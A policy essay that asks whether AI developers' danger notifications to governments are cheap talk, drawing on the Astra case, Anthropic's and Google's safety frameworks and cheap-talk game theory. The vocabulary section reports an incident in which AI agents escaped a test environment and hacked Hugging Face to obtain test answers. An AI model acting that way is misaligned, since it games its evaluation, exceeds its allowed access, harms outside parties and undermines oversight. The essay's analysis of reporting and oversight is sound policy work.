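# Are Danger Notifications to Governments Cheap Talk Without Binding Authority?

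## What is a danger notification, and why do some call it cheap talk?

A danger notification is a message from an AI developer telling a government that one of the developer's models has reached a dangerous level of ability or poses a serious risk that is not yet under control. Some developers have promised to send such messages. Critics doubt that the messages achieve much, because the officials who receive them often have no legal power to hold a model back, and because the developer decides when there is anything to report.

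In early August 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra and found a marked jump in its coding and hacking ability. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level its own rules call Critical. A model is Critical under those rules if, with no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing.

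Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The government had no settled procedure for handling such notices. Selected companies had received a briefing on a planned review process that same week, but they still did not know how long a review would take or who would see their models.

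The federal office with the skills to assess a model like Astra is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department with about $15 million to spend in 2026. By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), but most writing about it uses the old one. The office cannot order anyone to do anything, and according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty even to listen to it. The June 2026 executive order that set up federal review of frontier models did not change this. It asks companies to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and it rules out mandatory licensing, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How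 AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) explains.

So OpenAI decided what to do next. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that the company's own safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, it released the model and described the remaining risks in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but its rules required stronger safeguards at the Critical level whether or not the government knew. The delay alone is therefore no evidence that telling the government made a difference.

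### The vocabulary

Astra is a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Many companies that build such models have published a *safety framework*, their own rules for testing models for severe dangers and responding to any they find. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by a large group of experts backed by some 30 countries, counts at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework by November 2025. Most of the frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously.

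A framework contains *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous ability that are supposed to trigger stronger protections. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have a certain safeguard in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes such commitments as a tool that actors with quite different means of enforcement could use, though most of the discussion at the time was about voluntary promises by companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared elements.

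Developers seldom find that a model has clearly crossed a danger threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced either that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's August statement took the same form. This wording is cautious, and it also leaves a good deal of judgment to the company.

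An *incident report*, by contrast, describes harm or danger that has already happened. In July 2026, for example, agents running on OpenAI models (Astra was not among them) escaped their closed environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the law required OpenAI to report this. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report four categories of "critical safety incidents". Three require actual harm, and the fourth requires that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the break-in arguably fell outside all four. A bad test result with no victim and no deception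 fits those definitions even less well.

Another difference is that incidents tend to leave traces outside the company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. If a developer keeps quiet about an alarming test result, outsiders may have no way of knowing.

### The argument in five steps

No single text seems to set out the whole case against danger notifications. Critics have argued the parts of it separately, and mostly about safety frameworks or incident reports. Put together, the parts run as follows:

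1. The developer decides whether the trigger for a notification has been met.
2. The developer can rewrite the trigger.
3. Competition punishes a developer that holds back.
4. The government office that receives the notification cannot compel the developer to do anything.
5. Therefore the notification changes little.

The policy paper *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) comes closest to stating the argument in full. Ayobami observes that each company sets its own thresholds, so one might halt a model that another would call safe and release. Meta's framework, for instance, required protections only when a model had every ability needed for a given threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had only some of them. Oversight also tends to be internal, as at Google DeepMind, where a company council reviews how the framework is applied.

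In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher makes a similar case from disputes in early 2026. When OpenAI released a coding model it rated High for cyber ability, critics said its framework required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement did not apply. Two outside analysts found the wording clear enough. Gallagher concludes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. The same problem applies to notifications, since whoever interprets the threshold also decides whether there is anything to notify.

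The easiest premise to document is that developers can rewrite their triggers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of several systems of AI governance, states that "[c]ommitments are revised unilaterally." Ayobami found that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserved the right in a footnote to an earlier version of its policy to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed or came close to a threshold without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development when safeguards fell short. California and New York now require developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but Gallagher notes that nothing in current law stops a company from weakening its framework.

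The premise about competition has the most supporters. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that companies can break their safety policies without serious repercussions and that the pursuit of profit erodes those policies even when companies mean well. It drew on an essay in *The Economist* by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI board members whose experience there had persuaded them that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes the pressure as a prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others stay careful.

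Competition also affects how companies judge their own systems. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying the old rules created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, if crossing a threshold would cost a company months of sales, the people interpreting the test results know it, and that pressure is probably a more serious problem for notifications than outright lying.

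Critics who rely on the last premise, that the receiver cannot compel, want quite different remedies. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes voluntary review by CAISI as "not a durable solution" and calls for a law that would keep a model off the market if it fails review. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found the same weakness in a proposal to make CAISI's evaluation mandatory. CAISI still could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools. Arnold and Llerena write, "Information is only as valuable as the actions it informs." A report that stays in an agency with little authority costs almost as much to produce as one that reaches a person who can use it.

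Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI, said more bluntly at an event in August 2026 that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026). Arnold was speaking about incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, so the remark only indirectly supports the case against danger notifications. Arnold asked for mandatory incident reports with a power to investigate, a view into how companies use unreleased models internally, and a government able to respond, but did not call for a government veto.

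### Two complaints under one name

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send, that binds no one and that cannot be checked. People who apply the phrase to danger notifications tend to conflate two complaints. The first is that a government has no good reason to rely on what the developer tells it, or on the developer's silence. The premises about who judges whether the trigger has been met, who rewrites the trigger and how competition affects both decisions support this complaint. The second is that the government may believe the developer completely and still be unable to act.

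Unreliable warnings and a lack of binding authority are separate problems. A regulator with full power to block releases would still lack reliable information if developers slanted their test results. An honest, detailed warning with all the evidence attached may still have no effect if it goes to an office whose advice nobody has to follow. Strictly speaking, that warning is not cheap talk, because the receiver can check it.

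The complaint about the sender applies more strongly to notices that are never sent than to those that are. OpenAI's August announcement came with a delay to a major product. A company might like a reputation for building formidable models, but delaying a major product is an expensive way to get one. Silence is harder to interpret because outsiders can't distinguish a developer with nothing dangerous in its laboratory from one that has persuaded itself its results fell just short of the threshold.

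The complaints should be kept apart because the evidence bears on them differently. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord that *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Independent audits are a main part of it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31. If the auditors get to see the test results, a government will have better grounds for believing a notification, or for believing that none was due. The audits would not, however, give CAISI any new power.

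*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, US export controls took two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, offline worldwide for 18 days. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The premise that the receiver of a notification cannot compel anything is therefore true of CAISI, which does the testing, but much less true of the government around it. The administration had already used such a power when OpenAI got in touch in August, which makes the Astra case harder to interpret than it first appears.

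Defenders of notifications argue that they can matter even when the government cannot compel a company to act. They say good rules need information first, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points to a growing expert consensus that reporting safety information to trusted people in government and industry is key to governing the technology well. Wildeford adds that airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily long before regulators wrote them into law, and that a company that breaks a public promise risks its reputation and perhaps a negligence suit. Governments also have ways to get what they want without a statute. The James Madison Institute, which opposes coercive control of AI models, holds that the administration can reach its goals through voluntary testing, while *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the voluntary review system as de facto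 licensing. Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet Transformer finds that it has more influence in its government than CAISI does in Washington, with almost six times the funding and a chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister.

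## What do developers promise to tell governments?

The widest promise to keep governments informed dates from May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were among them. The companies agreed to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit justified. Even then, they were to share more detailed information with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

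That gives each signatory a reason to talk to its government, but it is not a promise to send a danger notification. No particular test result triggers the commitment, it has no deadline, and the company judges what is appropriate. A company could arguably meet it with a routine briefing. Anthropic and Google have written more specific promises into their safety frameworks, and the wording of those promises determines what each company would tell a government.

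### Anthropic's promise, and its removal

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, included a one-sentence promise that the company "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" when one of its models needs safeguards above AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Each level is a package of security measures and limits on use, and ASL-2 was the default for all Anthropic's models when the policy took effect. The next level, ASL-3, is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from misusing a model or stealing it.

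A model needed at least some ASL-3 protection if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If the company's tests failed to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Doubt therefore counted in favor of giving notice, which is unusual and probably the best feature of the clause.

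The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They also resolved unintentional ambiguities in the policy.

Anthropic's clause on notifying the government named no agency, set no deadline and did not describe what the notice would contain. The company aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, but it had no similar target for telling the government. It could have kept its promise by sending one sentence to a federal office after the model was already on sale. A footnote added that Anthropic would "likely" share details of its tests of unreleased models with a US government entity. This was the weakest wording, yet it covered the most useful information, because officials have the fewest other ways to learn about unreleased models.

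Officials would also have learned little from the notices once all of a company's best models needed ASL-3, because each new model would have triggered another identical one. The clause did not distinguish a model that could help an amateur from one that could substantially help a state weapons program. Anthropic had a higher threshold for the latter, but both needed more than ASL-2, so both would have triggered the same notice.

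Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole of the previous policy in February 2026. Its seven governance commitments cover matters such as staff complaints, outside reviews and changes to the policy, but none is to tell a government about a dangerous model. Anthropic had published four more versions by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an eighth commitment, to brief the trust that helps oversee the company, but still none to notify a government. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes Version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to its reasons elsewhere, but the entries do not mention the removed clause on notifying a government.

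In the rewrite, Anthropic instead promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its test evidence, its safeguards and its view of the overall risk. Officials can read these reports, and the evidence makes them more useful than a bare notice. But the public version may leave out trade secrets and anything that could help an attacker, which is the material an official assessing the danger would want.

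The reports also have a gap for models that stay inside the company. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic had 30 days to publish a discussion of any internal model that posed significant risks, including from chemical and biological weapons, beyond those of its public models. By Version 3.4, Anthropic had limited this rule to risks from automated AI research and from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend), so an internal model that was alarming only for its knowledge of biology would no longer trigger the rule.

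Version 3.4 still includes one promise to share information with officials. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will work out the most worrying ways this could happen and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations for detection and response. This advice about a type of threat could be very useful to a health or defense agency, but the company could give it without disclosing how a particular model scored.

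Anthropic may still have a duty to report some things to governments. It handles legal requirements, such as those of California's AI safety law, in separate compliance documents.

### Google's promise

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) covers the models of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The framework's main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. If Google assesses that a model has reached one and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", provided that sharing helps to make frontier AI safer.

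Together, these qualifications leave Google a great deal of discretion. It promises only to aim to tell governments, and only if it decides that the model has reached the level, that the risk is both material and unmitigated, and that telling them would help. Each qualification can be defended, since officials do not need a letter about every model whose risks are under control, and some details would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

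The word "unmitigated" probably limits the number of notices most. Under the same framework, Google releases a model that has reached a critical level only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. If the process works, a released model should almost never meet the condition for a notice. The clause would apply mainly after a danger is discovered but before safeguards are complete, or after safeguards fail.

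Competition can also affect the judgment. When Google decides whether the risk from a release is acceptable, it may consider what rival models can already do. If they are similarly capable and poorly protected, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning has some merit, but a company that applies it to releases may also apply it when deciding whether a risk is "material". A government would then be told less just as the industry as a whole became more dangerous.

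Google also has earlier warning points. Reaching an alert threshold, set slightly below each critical level, prompts the company to examine the model and prepare a response. The newer Tracked Capability Levels mark risks that are significant but not severe. Neither triggers the disclosure clause, although Google may consult governments at earlier stages "where appropriate".

Google's clause is better than Anthropic's old one on content. The information Google shares may include the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of the tests, checks on how robust those results are, and the plans for safeguards. An official with that material could check the company's conclusion, which would bring the notice closer to *verifiable disclosure*, in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot easily lie about it. However, the word "may" means Google does not have to include any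 of this material, and confidentiality takes priority over sharing it.

| | Anthropic, Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google, Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model needs safeguards above ASL-2, or tests cannot show otherwise | No notice clause; regular public reports, plus extra ones for some models | Model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to the public |
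| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports | Google, with no named official |
| Verb | "will notify" | "will publish" | "aim to share" |
| Recipient | A relevant US government entity | The public | Appropriate government authorities |
| Deadline | None | Every 3 to 6 months; 30 days for some internal models | None |
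| Content | Not specified | Test evidence, safeguards and overall risk, with redactions | May include model details, test results and safeguard plans |
| What follows | Company adds safeguards; no step for the government | Outside review in some cases; no step for the government | Company reduces the risk before release; no step for the government |

The bottom row supports the critics' premise that a government that receives a notification cannot compel the company to do anything. Neither company promised to wait for a reply before going ahead. As with OpenAI's rules for Astra, the same safeguards would be required whether or not the government knew.

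The wording also affects what officials can learn from silence. While Anthropic's old clause was in force, a government that trusted the company could infer from silence that no model needed ASL-3, or at least that a notice was on its way. Silence from Google could mean that no model has reached a critical level. It could also mean that one has, but Google considers the risk under control or sees no use in telling anyone.

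### One test result under three policies

Suppose a company's existing models all need only basic safeguards, and it trains a new model. Its testers find that the new model gives people with an ordinary science degree real help toward making a biological weapon, but they cannot tell whether the help is enough to cross the company's threshold. The company decides to let only its own researchers use the model for three months while it works on safeguards.

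Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, so under its Version 2.2 it would have to treat the model as needing ASL-3 and notify the US government. The notice might arrive the next day or after the three months were over, and it might contain no test results, but some federal office would eventually receive it.

Under Version 3.4, Anthropic would not have to give such notice. The 30-day rule would not apply, because the danger concerns biological weapons. The next regular Risk Report would not have to cover the model while it stayed inside the company. If the model was significantly more capable than those Anthropic had already analyzed, the company would publish a risk analysis when it released the model. The government would then find out at the same time as everyone else, about three months after the test.

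Google's framework would probably not lead to a notice either. The disclosure clause applies when Google assesses that a model has reached a critical level, and the testers in this example are unsure whether it has. Even if more testing confirmed that it had, Google could reasonably hold that a well-guarded model with no outside users poses no material risk to the public. The framework does not require safeguards against misuse while a model is used only internally. If those safeguards were ready by release, the risk would no longer be unmitigated, and Google could have followed its framework without telling a government.

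Google would be much more likely to send a notice if somebody stole the model during those three months, but the notice would then partly be a report of a theft that had already happened.

The result changes if the alarming test concerns hacking, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. In Version 2.2, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as an ability to keep assessing but had not yet set a threshold for them, so a high score would not have triggered a notice unless the company decided that the model needed stronger safeguards anyway. None of the four thresholds in Version 3.4 is specifically about hacking. Google has a critical level for cyberattacks, so its hedged clause is the only one of the three that clearly covers the case. A firm promise to notify a government is of little use if none of the triggers covers the danger that government cares about.

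### The promise to ask for regulation

Version 2.2 contained another promise to the US government, in the footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a rival. The reasoning was that if a careless rival already posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic's own models would add little to it. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

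Critics have mostly noticed the permission to lower safeguards, but the attached promise also deserves some attention because it would have led to a very different message from an ordinary danger notification. Anthropic would have told the government that voluntary restraint had failed and asked for rules that would presumably bind Anthropic too. Such a request is easier to believe than a reassurance, because a company that did not fear its rivals' carelessness would have less reason to invite regulation of itself. It would not prove good faith, since a leading developer may also want rules that burden its competitors. The promise also had no deadline and no measure of what counted as a significant investment.

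Anthropic removed the footnote in its 2026 rewrite, which also ended its commitment to maintain some safeguards regardless of what its rivals did. The new policy has a weaker requirement. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, its Risk Report must describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the oversight trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must therefore account for its lobbying afterward, but it no longer promises beforehand to make a significant effort.

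Anthropic has nonetheless kept asking for regulation. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused general release of new advanced models. A government can learn from a public pause that something worries the developer, even if the developer's policy has no notice clause.

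### Channels outside the frameworks

Governments can also learn about models without waiting for a developer to decide that a model has crossed the developer's own threshold. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Government testers may spot a danger that the company has missed or played down, but only if the company hands over the right model early enough.

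Amodei describes embedded evaluators as having access similar to an employee's, so they might notice a worrying result in a model that no government tester has received. Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the September accord with the White House covers audits, internal controls and board oversight.

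The terms of the federal review process are harder to compare with the companies' promises. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government has not published its rules for frontier models, so outsiders cannot check whether it asks companies to report dangerous test results, or how soon.

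## When does a warning without force carry information or change a decision?

A government that receives a danger notification has to decide how far to believe it, and then what to do. Economists have studied similar problems for decades, usually involving investors or buyers, and their models are simple enough to adapt to a developer and a government. In these models, unenforceable warnings can be more useful than the phrase "cheap talk" suggests, but the results depend on conditions that AI developers may not meet.

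### When free messages are honest

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of cheap talk. A sender has information that a receiver lacks. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender cannot commit in advance to being honest, nor can the receiver commit to a mild response.

Suppose the sender is a developer that knows how dangerous its model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The government then chooses a level of restriction, from 0 (free release) to 1 (a complete stop). The government wants the restriction to equal the danger, while the developer wants it to be lower by a fixed amount, *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual restriction and the one it wants. Jiang's (2025) lecture slides, in *Module 4*, use the same mathematics to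 describe a manager who wants to invest more than the shareholders would like. The bias is reversed here because a developer presumably wants less restriction.

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the government believes any number the developer reports. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.7 wants a restriction of 0.6, so it reports 0.6. Officials soon learn to add 0.1 to every report. The developer then reports 0.5, officials adjust again, and so on, so no exact reporting scale can remain stable.

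A cruder vocabulary can survive. Imagine only two messages, "low" and "high", with a cutoff at *c*. A government that hears "low" knows only that the danger lies between 0 and *c*, so its best response is the midpoint, *c*/2. If it hears "high", its best response is (1 + *c*)/2. The messages are honest only if a developer exactly at the cutoff does not care which one it sends. That developer wants a restriction of *c* − *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

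*c* − *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 0.5 + 2*b*.

With *b* at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7, and the government responds with 0.35 to a "low" report or 0.85 to a "high" one. If the danger is exactly at the cutoff, the developer wants a response of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from each. If the danger is 0.5, the developer wants 0.4 and truthfully reports "low". If the danger is 0.9, it wants 0.8 and truthfully reports "high", because 0.85 is much closer to what it wants than 0.35. The developer reports truthfully without the threat of a penalty because it wants a very dangerous model restricted almost as heavily as the government does.

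A third message would not work at this level of conflict. The same indifference condition makes each category narrower than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4, and three such categories fit between 0 and 1 only if *b* is below 1/12. As *b* grows, the cutoff for "high" rises, and it reaches 1 when *b* is 0.25, leaving the developer with no informative message. Crawford and Sobel showed that honest communication takes this interval form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired a faulty proof in that paper and confirmed the theorem.

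The table gives the government's average loss for several values of *b*. With no message, the government would always choose 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. The last column shows the government's average loss if the developer set the restriction instead of the government.

| Conflict of interest (*b*) | Most messages possible | Danger at which the top warning starts | Government's loss if it decides after hearing the message | Government's loss if the developer decides |
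|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | No warning | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | No warning | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At *b* = 0.1, cheap talk that nobody can check removes more than three-fifths of the government's loss. The last column shows that when *b* is below about 0.29, a government with no power at all does better in this model than one that decides for itself on the basis of cheap talk. The developer hides detail from a government that would use it to impose more restriction than the developer wants, and for moderate values of *b* the missing detail adds more to the government's loss than the developer's bias would.

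That supports self-regulation only if the conflict of interest, *b*, is small. Nobody seems to have measured *b*, but it could easily be above 0.3 if most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers while the developer bears the whole cost of a delay.

The developer is also worse off because it cannot commit. Its average loss in the model is the government's loss plus *b* squared, or 0.041 with two messages at *b* = 0.1. If it could bind itself before testing to report the exact danger, its loss would fall to 0.01. A clause in a safety framework could bind it in this way, but only if the company could not reinterpret or rewrite the clause after seeing the results. The power to rewrite the trigger can therefore hurt both the company and the public, although critics treat it as a benefit to the company at the public's expense.

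### Where cheap talk fails, and where it does better than expected

The model assumes that the developer wants more restriction when its system is more dangerous. Without that assumption, the developer has no incentive to report honestly. Wolitzky (2024) gives the example, in the MIT game theory notes *Lecture 4*, of a sender who always wants the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If a company wants permission to release its system regardless of its test results, it will send whichever message wins permission, and officials will learn nothing from it.

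Even when interests are fairly close, a useless outcome, which economists call a babbling equilibrium, is always possible. If an agency files notices without reading them, the developer has no reason to write them carefully, and the agency then has no reason to read them. Wolitzky describes research in which a slight disincentive to lie, or a small chance that the sender is simply honest, favors the most informative outcome under certain conditions. Staff who dislike misleading officials could provide that disincentive.

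Warnings are also easier to believe than reassurances. In the example with *b* at 0.1, "high" narrows the danger to a range of 0.3, while "low" leaves a range of 0.7. Jiang describes a related result by Morgan and Stocken, in which investors don't know whether a stock analyst has a motive to talk up a share, so they can believe the analyst's bad news but not the good news. By the same reasoning, officials who are unsure of a developer's motives should take its warnings more seriously than its reassurances.

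A developer that always wants as little restriction as possible can still be honest about comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants to sell either one to a buyer who will take at most one. Truthfully naming the better good raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds, and the buyer benefits too. A developer might likewise tell officials honestly whether hacking or biology is the more worrying side of a new model, if the answer does not change the total burden on the company. This would help an office with few testers decide what to examine first, though Wolitzky cautions that this kind of equilibrium may not hold if the sender's preferences change slightly.

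### What a warning is worth to a government that cannot stop the model

So far we have assumed that the government can choose any restriction, but CAISI, the federal testing office, cannot impose one. To see what a warning is worth to a receiver without that power, suppose that a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes 100 units of harm, and stopping a release causes 5.

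Without a warning, releasing such a model causes an expected loss of 2, while stopping it causes a loss of 5, so release is better. If a developer always detects the danger and always gives notice, a government with binding authority stops only the dangerous model, and its expected loss falls to 2% of 5, or 0.1. The warning therefore reduces the expected loss by 1.9.

If an attempt to stop the release succeeds with probability *q*, the warning is worth 1.9*q*, assuming a failed attempt does no harm. At *q* = 0 the warning is worth nothing, as the critics argue. But an office's lack of legal power rarely makes *q* zero. Officials can still ask a company to stop the release, and a company that wants government contracts or fears bad publicity may agree.

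The government may also be able to use a warning to prepare. Suppose it can spend 1 on preparations that reduce the harm by 30. Preparing for every new model would be wasteful, since it would cost 1 and save only 0.6 on average. Preparing only after a warning is clearly worthwhile, because it cuts the total loss from 100 to 71. The expected loss then falls from 2 to 1.42 (2% of 71), so the warning is worth 0.58 even to a government that cannot delay the model at all.

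| What the government can do after a warning | Expected loss | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 0 |
| Ask the developer to stop, with a 30% chance of success | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| Prepare | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| Prepare and ask | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Compel a stop | 0.10 | 1.90 |

The figures are invented, and their proportions matter more than their size. Preparation and persuasion together recover about half the value of full binding authority. They would recover far less if preparation barely reduced the harm, as might happen with a model that could help design a new pathogen with no treatment. Preparation could reduce the harm much more for a model that finds flaws in ordinary software, because its owners can fix them.

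Preparing is also justified on weaker evidence than stopping. In this example, stopping a release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 5%, while preparing is worthwhile above about 3.3%. A notice that raises officials' estimate from 2% to 4% would justify preparing for a release but not blocking it. A vague notice, such as OpenAI's about Astra, may therefore be more useful to a government that can prepare than to one that can only permit or prohibit.

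*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* sets out what officials can do with safety information without compelling anyone. They can consult government experts in fields such as public health and national security, ask the developer for more detail about its design decisions, and request or run further tests, perhaps with independent auditors. They can also recommend changes to regulatory standards. Other developers can use the same information to check their own models for the newly discovered danger and improve their safeguards. Under the paper's proposal, only companies that contribute information about risks would receive it from others, so a company would have a reason to report even if no official ever acted.

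Most of these steps require more detail than an announcement that a threshold has been crossed. For cyber risks, the paper suggests that developers report penetration test results and evidence that a model can discover software flaws, write malware or copy itself. For biological risks, its examples include whether a model can explain how to acquire or make a dangerous pathogen and whether it can suggest alternatives to a controlled one. A cybersecurity agency could use the cyber details to advise power grid operators, but it could do much less with a notice that some unnamed ability had reached a "critical" level.

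However, the paper lists the resources and "legal authority to design and implement policy responses" among the qualities a government recipient needs, alongside technical competence, independence and the ability to keep secrets. The 0.58 in the example also depends on officials hearing of the danger soon enough to prepare. If the notice arrives on the day of release, most of that value may be gone. Neither Anthropic's old clause nor Google's current one sets a deadline.

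### Evidence the government can check

A notice with test results attached is verifiable disclosure if officials can confirm that the results are genuine. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the two main traditions in the economics of communication, and traces the first to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

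Milgrom describes an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, that chooses which true facts to show a decision-maker. Even if the party shows only the good results, the decision-maker can draw conclusions from what is missing.

Suppose every developer has tested its model, and danger is scored on the same scale from 0 to 1. If officials assumed that a silent developer's model had average danger, 0.5, every developer with a lower score would publish it to get lighter treatment. The silent ones would then all have scores above 0.5, with an average of 0.75. Once officials realized this, developers with scores between 0.5 and 0.75 would publish too. This would continue until only the developer with the worst result had no reason to publish, and officials could infer that result from its silence.

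Milgrom gives a shorter proof that no firm can hide anything that matters. A firm can always reveal everything, so whatever it reports must leave it looking at least as good as the full truth would. A rational decision-maker's beliefs must also be right on average, so if some firms looked better than they were, others would have to look worse. Those others would do better by revealing everything.

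An AI developer left to choose will volunteer reassuring results and stay silent about alarming ones. The usual notice clause asks developers to notify the government only when they find danger, so officials who rely on it will take silence as reassurance, which is what a developer with something to hide would want. Officials would learn more if developers reported results for every model, because a missing report would then be a warning. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports come closer to this than its old notice clause did, although they do not cover every internal model promptly.

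The argument also holds only if the receiver has some influence over the sender. Developers in the example publish their good scores because officials would otherwise restrict them more. If officials can do nothing that a developer cares about, it can stay silent without being harmed by their suspicion. Silence can still hurt a developer when the government lacks binding authority, for instance if the government is a large customer or if investors share its suspicion.

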